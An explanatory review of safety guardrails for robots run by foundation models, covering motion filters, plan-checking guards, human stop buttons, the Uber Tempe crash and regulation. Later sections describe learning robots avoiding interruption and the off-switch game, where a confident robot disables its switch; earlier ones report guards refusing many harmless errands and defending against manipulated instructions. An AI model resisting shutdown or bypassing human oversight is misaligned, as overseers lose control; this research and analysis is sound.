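In tests on simulated household robots that had to find, pick up or fetch objects, a method that considered only the safety of the next action reduced the average safety cost, a running penalty for unsafe events, by 36% to 88% across six settings. But the success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points, and the robots' runs were shorter, so some of the improvement came from doing less. In one search for an apple, the unmodified model failed with a cost of 23, and the next-action method ended early with a cost of 3.

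Nguyen and colleagues' method reached the apple with a cost of 11. It reconsiders an action mainly when the robot is about to repeat one that has already failed or led to a collision, and it favors alternatives that seem more likely to leave a way forward. Across the six settings, it reduced the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept success within 2.5 points of the unmodified model. These gains are useful, but the method estimates the chance of a way forward from simple signs such as recent failures and cannot prove that one exists. An extended version that simulated a few possible futures completed 52 of 172 tasks without any safety cost, up from 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

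### What the guarantee depends on

Hu and colleagues prove that their gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet their arm had collisions in 31.1% of runs. The proof assumes that the system has chosen the right obstacle, that the depth data are accurate, and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. They attribute most of the collisions to failures of those assumptions, and some to parts of the arm that the proof doesn't cover. Any filter's guarantee depends on its model of motion, its sensors and its list of forbidden states.

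If the model of motion is wrong, the robot may not move as the filter calculated. Suppose engineers set k to 1.5, which uses all the braking available on a level floor. The filter then allows 1.0 m/s at 1.17 m from a person. Going down a 1-in-12 ramp, the robot needs 0.93 m to stop, so it ends up 0.24 m from the person instead of 0.5 m. With k = 1, it would have started slowing at 1.5 m and could still have stayed 0.5 m away. A cautious setting can therefore make up for some errors in the model, but it makes the robot drive more slowly. Agarwal's results suggest that such errors matter for arms too. In one test with a moving obstacle, collisions still occurred in 18.4% of runs when the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and motion, compared with 22.4% when it relied on cameras.

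A sensor error can be more dangerous because the filter's calculations still look correct. If the scanner overestimates distances by 0.3 m, the delivery robot will come within 0.2 m of a person while calculating that it is 0.5 m away. If the scanner detects the body of someone in a wheelchair but misses feet that stick out 0.6 m in front, the robot can run into the feet without breaking its distance rule. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but that doesn't help with a person or object that the sensors miss entirely. In one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model named the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs, and the filter then protected that object instead.

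The delivery robot can avoid that problem by measuring distances with a conventional safety scanner, but a filter that gets its obstacle data from a vision-language model is only as dependable as that model. Zhong and colleagues claim that their system always enforces its listed limits, however badly the learned parts perform, but say this is "not a certificate of physical safety". Their claim does not cover sensor blind spots, unexpected loads or obstacles that change shape.

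A filter doesn't protect against dangers missing from its list of forbidden states, but the list can also be too long. If it treated every approaching person as a hazard, the delivery robot would back away from the nurse coming to collect the medicine, unless engineers added an exception for when the robot is stationary at its delivery point.

Some researchers want people to state new limits in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested learned filters that take such instructions and found that they reduced collisions. But when the filters had to work from images and language instead of exact obstacle positions, collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks, which involved grabbing and wiping.

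## Checking instructions and plans for robots run by foundation models

A delivery robot can hand patient A the medicine meant for patient B while moving slowly and touching no one, so a safety filter on its movements would approve every command. To catch this mistake, a guardrail has to compare the robot's planned action with what hospital staff want done.

Often the command alone doesn't contain enough information for that comparison. *RoboSafe* (2025) gives the example of a household robot that switches on a microwave. This is harmless if the microwave contains food but dangerous if it contains a metal fork, even though the command and the movement are the same.

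### One gate for plans, another for motor commands

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed an architecture that combines checks on meaning with checks on movement. They define action safety as keeping within physical limits, such as joint ranges and collision distances, and decision safety as acting appropriately in the circumstances. A robot that pours coffee too fast fails at decision safety. They add human-centred safety, which depends on whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. A delivery robot that silently followed a patient down a corridor could fail at human-centred safety even if it kept a safe distance.

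A monitoring layer assesses the robot's perception, plans and motor commands, using extra sensors or separate models. It passes its findings to two gates. The decision gate screens each plan and can block it, request a new one or ask the user what they meant. The action gate adjusts motor commands as the robot moves, like the filters in the previous section. In the medicine example, the monitoring layer could compare the code on the package with the code on patient A's wristband. If the codes didn't match, the decision gate would block the handover and call a nurse.

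The gates can interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there holding the pan. They propose that the monitoring layer instead convert the danger into a minimum distance for the action gate to enforce, for example 1.0 m for a hot object instead of 0.3 m. The robot could then slow down, go round the child and put the pan somewhere further away. The decision gate would reject the plan only if the action gate could not maintain that distance.

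Checking meaning also takes time, especially if a large model does it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate be more cautious until the decision gate has finished. This works for the delivery robot, which can set off for the ward while a model checks the errand, because nothing irreversible happens until the drawer opens. It works less well for a robot that is already pouring a liquid.

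The architecture has a large gap when a vision-language-action model controls the robot. Such a model produces no explicit plan, so Kim and colleagues bypass the decision gate and rely on the action gate, supplemented by signals of the model's uncertainty. They acknowledge that this provides only limited decision safety. If the model was wrong about whose medicine the robot was holding but showed no uncertainty, there would be no warning. A hospital could still check the instruction beforehand and the package at the drawer, but not the steps in between.

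Human-centred safety is hard to reduce to a rule. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* describes an observer program that scores each reply a model proposes before the robot speaks. If the user seems frustrated, for example, the reply might need an empathy score of at least 0.50. The observer would reject a reply that scored 0.21 and make the model try again, but it would accept 0.47 if it allowed a small tolerance. The researchers used this design in a small social robot that helped adults with autism practise small talk at home. They don't claim formal guarantees for it, since the user's mood and the reply's empathy are both estimates.

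### From a safety manual to a runtime check

Hospitals and laboratories write their safety rules for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns such rules into software that checks a robot's actions. One example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases toxic chlorine gas.

First, a language model trained for the job reads the rule and fills in six fields.

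| Field | Value for this rule | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility | Which check the software runs |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | What the check looks for |
| Actions | Pour, transfer, mix | When the check applies |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance | What must be true |
| Severity | High | How prominently the software logs a violation |
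| Response | Block | What happens to the action |

Ordinary software then takes over. It rejects the result if a field is missing, if a substance is not in its register or if none of its existing checks fits. Otherwise it builds a monitor from a library of ready-made checks. For this rule, the monitor looks up the two substances, a and b, and forbids the transfer if

b ∈ inc(a) or a ∈ inc(b),

where inc(a) is the list of substances that are incompatible with a.

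Suppose the robot is about to pour acid into a flask. Pouring is one of the listed actions, so the monitor looks up the flask in a running record of what every container holds. If the flask holds sodium hypochlorite (bleach), the monitor blocks the pour. If it holds water, the pour goes ahead and the software adds the acid to the record, so the monitor would block a later attempt to add bleach. No language model runs while the robot works, so the monitor always gives the same answer for the same record and action.

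The record is a weak point. If a technician adds bleach by hand and nobody updates the record, the monitor will let the robot add the acid. A simulator tracks what is in every container, but a real laboratory would need sensors, barcodes or staff who reliably record every change.

A hospital could treat its medicine rule the same way. The actions would include unlocking a drawer and handing over a package, and the condition would be that the two codes match. If the language model omitted "place on the bedside table" from the list of actions, the check would never run when the robot left medicine there. Yang and colleagues attribute much of their system's benefit to identifying the right actions and substances. Their translator reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of rules from unfamiliar sources.

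### Conditions written during the task

Yang and colleagues' monitors can enforce only rules that people have written. The guard in *RoboSafe* is a vision-language model that writes new rules as the robot works. Before each action, it lists the objects in view and their relevant properties, such as whether they are sharp, and retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory. Guided by these, it writes short tests in code, such as a check that the object in the gripper is not a knife, fork or hammer. A standard Python interpreter runs the tests, and the guard blocks the action if any test detects a danger.

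Some dangers come from the order of actions. At the start of a task, the guard model identifies which steps must come before or after others. It might require the robot to take the fork out before switching on the microwave, or to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot misses such a step, the guard inserts it, and the original plan then continues. On a ward, such a condition could make the robot relock the medicine drawer immediately after each handover.

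This flexibility makes the conditions harder to inspect. A chemist could read a few hundred of Yang and colleagues' completed forms before the robot starts work, but nobody can review a condition that a model has just written. The guard also saves new conditions to its memory as long as their code runs without an error, even if the conditions are wrong, so one mistaken condition could influence later ones.

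### Admitting, watching and undoing

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) check what the robot has permission to do. They package each skill with a description of what must be true before it starts, which permissions it needs, how risky it is and how to undo it. For example, before the robot grasps an object, the object must be visible and the arm ready. To undo the grasp, the robot lets go and pulls back.

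When the planner requests a skill, the software first decides whether to admit the request. It then applies the rules for the current setting and may allow, refuse or modify the request, or refer it to a person. For example, it might slow the arm in a room shared with people. While the skill runs, a monitor compares measurements such as force and speed with their limits. If a measurement violates its limit, the software can pause, retry, roll back or hand over to a person. It logs every decision. A hospital could tighten the rules for a children's ward without retraining the planner.

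For the delivery robot, a rollback might mean closing the drawer again, but it can't recover a tablet that patient A has swallowed. The design also wouldn't catch the mix-up by default, because the robot has permission to hand over medicine. Someone would have to add a rule that the codes must match. If the governing software crashes, the robot halts, which would not suit a machine that supports a patient.

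### Test results

| System | Tasks | Hazards | Harmless tasks | Delay | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Chemistry scenarios, replayed from scripts | Caught 41 of 70 | Wrongly flagged 7 of 30 | No figure per check | No |
| *RoboSafe* | Household tasks | Hazardous tasks carried out fell from 84.1% to 4.8% | Completed tasks fell from 96.2% to 89.0% | 0.13 s rose to 0.15 s | Two demonstrations |
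| Qin and colleagues | Requests to a simulated arm on a mobile base | Blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests and detected 61.3% of violations during a task | Refused none | Under 1 µs | No |

Yang and colleagues' headline result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures are for robots with monitors, so the fall doesn't show the effect of adding a guardrail to a robot that had none. The 39.5% figure is for a system that used a general-purpose language model to translate the rules, and the 23.8% figure is for the full system. Matching text patterns, with no language model, gave 34.2%.

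The scripted scenarios in the table are more informative. With perfect translations, the monitors would have caught 54 of the 70 hazards, so translation errors account for 13 of the misses. The other 16 misses needed checks that the library lacked, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. Even with perfect translations, the monitors flagged 4 of the 30 safe scenarios.

The monitors seem to be fast. In a simulated pouring test, the full safety system raised the time per step only from 49.5 to 50.0 ms. The average run lengthened from 24.1 to 27.4 s, but the runs also had more steps.

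*RoboSafe*'s results look better when compared with those of other guards. ThinkSafe, which has a model judge each action directly, let through 7.6% of hazardous tasks but allowed the robot to complete only 24.1% of harmless ones. AgentSpec, which relies on handwritten rules, let the robot complete 91.2% of harmless tasks but let through 66.2% of hazardous ones. A guard can therefore do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. However, on long tasks where the order of steps mattered, *RoboSafe* raised the share of safe plans from 10.0% to only 36.7%.

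The extra 0.02 s for *RoboSafe* may not include the guard model's own reasoning, since a call to a large vision-language model usually takes much longer. The hardware evidence is limited to two demonstrations with a small desktop arm, which stopped before swinging a knife in one and before dropping a wooden block in the other.

Losing about seven in every hundred harmless tasks would matter on a ward, where hazardous instructions are rare. Suppose a hospital's robots are given 100,000 errands, of which 100 are hazardous. At *RoboSafe*'s rates, the guard would prevent about 80 of the hazardous errands and about 7,200 of the harmless ones. A nurse could override the wrong refusals, but with ninety of them for every correct one, many nurses would soon override refusals without reading the reason.

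Qin and colleagues attribute their perfect record on harmless requests to the simulation, which clearly separates what the robot may and may not do, and they expect false refusals in practice. The 61.3% detection rate is also largely an assumption, because the simulation gave the watcher a fixed chance of detecting a violation in each setting, and those chances averaged 60%.

The watcher detected people coming too close in only 24.8% of cases, because it checked for them only when set for shared spaces. A hospital would always use that setting, so the figure is a poor guide to performance on a ward, but nobody has measured a more relevant one. Rollbacks succeeded 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills can't be undone. The delay would probably remain small on real hardware, where Qin and colleagues expect each message between programs to take 100 to 500 µs.

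### When the guard makes the planner's mistake

If the planner misreads a smudged label, a guard model that looks at the same image may well misread it too. This problem of faults shared by two safety channels is the main objection to guardrails built on language models. Kim and colleagues concede this and call for ways to measure how much two models' failures overlap.

The results above show that the objection is not decisive. The planners in the *RoboSafe* tests used GPT-4o, and the guard used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planners carried out 84.1% of the hazardous tasks without the guard and 4.8% with it, so the guard missed roughly one in 18 of the tasks it needed to stop. This is the relevant measure because it tests the guard on the planners' own failures.

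The guard probably did so well because the planner's errors didn't come from a lack of knowledge. One of the tasks was to pour water on a switched-on laptop. GPT-4o presumably has the information that water damages laptops, but the planner's job was to carry out the instruction, while the guard's job was to look for danger. A second copy of the same model could catch many errors of that sort. It would help less with a smudged label, because looking for danger doesn't make the label easier to read. A rate of one in 18 is also far worse than the protective stop's one in 10,000.

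One way to make the guard more independent is to restrict what it reads. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which shields a trusted language model from the user's instructions. The model applies fixed safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes the results in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. The medicine rule would become

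always (hand over → codes match).

A conventional algorithm then changes the plan to follow the rules while staying as close as possible to what the user wanted. In simulated and real-world tests with deliberately manipulated instructions, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from over 92% to below 3%, without impairing safe plans. Shielding the guard stops users from manipulating it but doesn't help if it misinterprets the scene.

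Yang and colleagues use the language model only beforehand and let ordinary code do the checking. A translation error persists until someone finds it, but people have a fair chance of finding it because they can read the six fields and test the monitor with harmless liquids. *GARV* (2026) checks the routes that a robot's plan allows and returns either a route that breaks a rule or a certificate that none does. The certificate depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, so if the map omits a doorway into the MRI room, a certified plan could still lead there.

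Translating everything into logic can also make a robot less capable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a task with only soft time limits on which a language model that planned directly succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a system that first translated the instructions into temporal logic.

All these designs have trouble with hazards that nobody thought to write a rule for. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that prompts the user to create a new template when its library doesn't cover a hazardous command. This is a sensible way to extend the library, but the gate has to recognise the hazard first. The researchers report that the gate prevented unsafe commands on a real robot, but they don't give a failure rate for those trials.

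Another proposal is to run several guards and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* suggests that the robot could then ask a question or fall back on a cautious response. This would catch some misreadings, but not those that all the guards share. A barcode reader is a better second check on a smudged label because it doesn't depend on a vision model's reading of the text, but few questions about meaning have a similarly independent check.

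### Whether separate modules are necessary

Kim and colleagues argue that in open-ended settings, safety mechanisms built entirely into the model, or confined to one layer of the robot, cannot ensure action, decision and human-centred safety together. They support this with reasoning and worked examples, not experiments.

The argument for layered checks is right, since a distance filter can't detect that the robot has the wrong patient, and a check on the plan can't stop the robot when someone later steps into its path. When Qin and colleagues removed the watcher from their system, it still blocked 97.2% of unauthorised requests but detected no violations during tasks. This result illustrates the need for layers but doesn't really test it, because their simulation was set up so that only the watcher could detect those violations.

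It is less clear that the check on meaning has to be separate from the model. If the check must guarantee safety, a separate guard also fails, since Kim and colleagues accept that theirs is not a universal solution and that its independence is hard to establish. A well-trained model might be enough on its own if the standard is an acceptably low rate of harm, but that would have to be measured.

The available tests don't make that comparison. The unguarded planners in *RoboSafe* correctly refused only 2.3% of hazardous instructions, so almost any guard would have improved on them. The best language model in the health-attendant tests broke the rules on 6.3% of harmful instructions without a guard. The two tests used different instructions and scoring methods, so this figure can't be compared directly with *RoboSafe*'s 4.8%, but it shows that the planner makes a great difference. A fair test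 would put the same guard around a planner trained for safety and count how many of the planner's remaining mistakes the guard caught.

Adding more modules doesn't always help much either. In Yang and colleagues' pouring test, a filter on the arm's movements cut violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per run by itself, and the full system cut them to 0.6. Pouring depends mostly on careful movement, so the checks on meaning mattered less than they would on a ward.

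How much of the architecture a hospital needs therefore depends on what it lets the robot do. A delivery robot with a fixed list of errands falls outside the open-ended setting that Kim and colleagues have in mind. A protective stop and a code check at the drawer would cover its most serious dangers, and neither needs a language model. If the robot takes spoken requests from anyone on the ward, nobody can list the possible mistakes in advance, so a separate gate on its plans is prudent, though it has not been proven necessary. The hospital could test the gate against the planner's known mistakes and add a rule after an incident without waiting for the manufacturer to retrain the planner.

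## The human stop, and whether a learning machine will accept it

Any automatic check can miss a danger that a bystander would recognise, such as a robot about to roll over a patient's drainage tube. Hospitals therefore also rely on people to stop their robots. Someone has to press the stop button in time, and if the robot learns from experience, being stopped must not train it to avoid being stopped.

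### What has to happen before the brakes engage

To stop the delivery robot, a porter has to notice the problem, understand that the robot won't correct it, decide to intervene, reach the button and press it while there is still room to brake. In the earlier example, this took 1.5 s and the robot travelled 1.83 m before it stopped. If the stop takes another 0.2 s to act, the distance grows to 2.03 m, compared with 0.53 m for an automatic stop.

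Even 1.5 s is possible only if the porter is beside the robot and watching it. A porter following 3 m behind who speeds up to 1.6 m/s gains only 0.6 m each second, so it takes 5 s just to reach the button. With a wireless stop button, the porter wouldn't have to catch up with the robot, but would still have to be paying attention.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

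| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards a phone |
| 3.9 s | Predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for 1 s | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
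| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to see the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was streaming a television show and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 s.

The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the one-second delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the software's limit, as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at under 20 mph, assuming that the brakes acted instantly.

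The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

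The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. The crash shows that a person in the driver's seat is a poor reason to switch off an automatic stop. Watching television at the wheel is an extreme lapse, however, so the case cannot tell us how often a conscientious supervisor would miss a hazard. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's braking active by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it put a second operator back in the car.

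### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

Inattention is a predictable result of supervising a machine that usually works. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes an "automation conundrum" in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice a problem and intervene effectively. The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

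How much the machine does also affects how quickly a person can take over. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart. For half of them, the software highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, it missed 6 of 30 conflicts. The students who had made the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster than those who had only supervised.

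Students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they reported more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual, which is a concern for a nurse near the end of a night shift. They resolved more when they trusted the software more than usual, but an earlier study by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down.

The students faced a failure about every 15 minutes. If the delivery robot's planner brings it dangerously close to someone once in 1,000 hours, a porter could watch it for months of full-time shifts without seeing this happen. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting rare failures, so the student results probably understate the problem on a ward.

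Direct evidence from operating theatres mostly concerns robots that surgeons steer themselves, and even these can reduce attention. In the survey *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, 49 of 152 respondents agreed that robotic surgery had made them less aware of what was happening during an operation than conventional keyhole surgery did. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. The survey recorded opinions rather than measuring awareness, but *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a review, gives a plausible reason for the finding. A surgeon absorbed in the console can't see the patient, the robot's arms and the team clearly. The bedside staff have a better view, but they may disengage because the robot leaves them less to do.

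### Keeping the surgeon in charge

As surgical robots become more autonomous, surgeons operate less and supervise more. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, expect this to blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. Patients seem to want that responsibility to be clear. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot carried out the surgical steps.

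Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, propose that the surgeon should always be able to intervene, override the robot or stop it, and that the robot should signal when it is uncertain. They present this as an ethical framework and do not explain how to engineer it. Both disclose ties to the drug company Roche, though the proposal would restrict what manufacturers can sell rather than promote a product.

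The power to override is necessary, but human reaction time limits its use. In one of their fictional cases, a robot deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair. If the surgeon needs 1.5 s to react and the instrument is moving at 20 mm/s, it travels 30 mm before it stops. To stop within 2 mm, it could move at no more than about 1.3 mm/s, which would make most operations impractically slow.

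It would be better for the robot to pause before any step that is hard to reverse and wait for the surgeon's approval. The learned system SRT-H took eight such steps on each pig gallbladder, six clips and two cuts. If a surgeon spent 5 s checking each one, the checks would add only 40 s. The surgeon would no longer have to react faster than the instrument moves. However, a surgeon who has approved hundreds of correct cuts may start approving them without looking.

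Approval is also worth little if the surgeon can no longer operate by hand. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues that clinicians who become supervisors must know when to take over and keep enough skill to do it. *The digital scalpel* makes the same point using aviation, where reliance on autopilots weakened pilots' manual skills. A hospital could require surgeons to perform some operations without the automation, though this would somewhat reduce efficiency.

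### A robot that asks for help

If people are poor at constant watching, the robot could instead alert them when it needs help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a research version of the da Vinci robot that moved pieces of chicken and beef into a required shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, each proposed a movement, and the robot used the average. The warning sign was how their disagreement changed after the first step, and the amount of disagreement alone predicted failure poorly.

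Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 19 of 40 trials (47.5%). When it used disagreement about position as its signal, it requested help in 19 of the 21 trials it would have failed. A person then finished the task, which raised the success rate to 38 of 40 (95%). The robot also requested help in 4 of the 19 trials it could have completed alone. Adding disagreement about rotation caught one more failure but raised the number of needless requests from 4 to 9.

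Thompson and colleagues point out that a needless request can also cause harm, because it may distract the surgeon from another patient or robot. They therefore choose the threshold by weighing missed failures against failures that such distractions could cause. Their results are promising, but 40 trials on meat can't establish how the method would perform on living tissue. Networks trained on the same data can also predict the same wrong movement, in which case the robot would not call for help.

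### When interruptions distort learning

A robot that keeps learning on the job can also learn from being stopped. In reinforcement learning, the software learns to increase its reward, a score that its designers define. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1.0 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

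Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Imagine that the delivery robot can take a service corridor, worth 8, or go through a ward. At the ward door it can continue, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0. On half of its trips through the ward, a porter stops it at the door. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, update the value of choosing the ward route towards different targets:

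Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state (the ward door) and Q is the estimated value of an action there. The factor γ discounts later rewards, but this example ignores discounting. Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot takes next, even if the porter forces it to stop. The ward route therefore averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and the robot switches to the service corridor. Q-learning uses the best action available at the door, so the ward route keeps its value of 10. The robot keeps using that route and still stops when the porter intervenes.

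Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa does not, but it gains the property with a small change to its update, which after a forced stop uses the action the robot's own policy would have chosen. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several machines that learn at the same time, as a hospital's robots might.

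Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if porters mostly stop the robot during the day, the remaining trips come mostly from the night, and the ward looks emptier than it is.

Their proof also requires the learning software to explore every option often enough, so the robot must sometimes ignore the button while it learns. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. On one of their schedules, the robot could ignore 1% of presses in a situation it had encountered 10,000 times. A hospital would have to confine that kind of learning to a simulator and give the real robot a button that is wired to the motor supply and works whatever the software has learned.

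The method also treats an interruption as unrelated to the task. That is sensible if the porter is only clearing the way for a bed. But if the porter stops the Q-learning robot because it keeps waking patients, the robot never learns to use the other corridor. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward, and in this case the designers haven't. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method, including those that adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

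Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) found in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that some learning systems can learn to resist interruption, while others remain indifferent to it.

### The off-switch game

Another approach treats the human stop as information about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it.

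Suppose the delivery robot is carrying urgent blood and the shortest route crosses a ward where staff may be resuscitating a patient. Crossing is worth +10 if the route is clear and −30 if the robot gets in the way. Standing still is worth 0. The robot estimates a 0.7 probability that the route is clear.

- Crossing without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
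- Deferring to a nurse who knows the situation is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is best because the nurse stops the robot in exactly the cases where crossing would do harm. In general, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action, π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E denotes an average over what the robot considers possible. In this example, Δ is 7 − 0 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always makes the right choice, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

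The result depends on a link between the person's decision and the value of the action, because a stop that comes at random gives the robot no reason to preserve its off switch. If the nurse allowed half of all requests at random, deferring would be worth ½ × (−2) = −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### When deferring no longer pays

If the nurse makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the way is clear, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 9e = 7 − 16e. With an error rate of 10%, that is still 5.4. The robot's confidence matters more than the nurse's error rate, as the table shows for the same rewards.

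| Robot's estimate that the way is clear | Cross without asking | Defer, nurse never errs | Defer, nurse errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2 | 7 | 5.4 | 44% |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 25% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Any error |

At 99% confidence, the robot calculates that a nurse who errs 10% of the time is no longer worth consulting, so it crosses without asking. At 100%, it does so if the nurse has any chance of being wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and also concludes that, if people are fallible, a robot will keep its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want.

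Sometimes a confident machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. But the robot uses its own estimate to decide whether to defer, so an overconfident robot may not defer when it should. If it is 99% sure when the true probability is 70%, it crosses without asking and averages −2, while deferring to the same nurse would have averaged 5.4.

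Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model people who err less often when more is at stake. That may fit a nurse who is thinking about the question, but it doesn't fit a distracted supervisor like the Uber operator, who would have missed a hazard whether it was trivial or fatal.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. For instance, the robot's camera might show that the ward is clear while a nurse elsewhere knows only the original odds. Crossing does not seem worth the risk to the nurse, who stops the robot and gives up a benefit of 10. Sending the nurse the camera image would help, because a robot can always defer to a rational person who has all the information it has. But simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire when both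 sides have only part of the information, according to the same analysis.

Making the robot doubt everything isn't a solution either. The basic game has no penalty for asking, but a real question takes up a nurse's time and delays the blood. When the robot is 90% confident, consulting a nurse who never errs is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 3. At 99% confidence, the limit is 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps and describes how, with suitable rewards, a machine could learn to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is low.

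These are mathematical models, and a typical delivery robot does not reason this way about its stop button. The wired button works regardless of the robot's incentives, but it can't help if the robot has learned to take routes where nobody is around to press it. A planner rewarded for fast deliveries could learn such routes without any representation of the button, as the Sarsa robot did when it switched to the service corridor. After each retraining, the hospital could compare the robot's new routes with its record of manual stops and investigate if the robot has begun to avoid the places where staff used to stop it.

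## What regulators require and what makers must show

Whether anyone has to check a retrained delivery robot depends on what the robot is for and where it works. In the United States, a surgical robot needs the FDA's permission, but a robot that only carries medicines is generally not a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before sale. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, can act against an employer who ignores a serious hazard, but the employer's legal duty here is to protect staff, not patients. In the European Union, new machinery rules will cover the delivery robot from January 2027.

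| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on surgical robots | Robots that a surgeon controls from the same operating room | Draft, and not binding even when final |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Medical devices that use generative AI | Request for comments |
| FDA classification orders | One type of medical device each | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including AI in many medical devices | Law, but not yet applicable to AI in medical devices |
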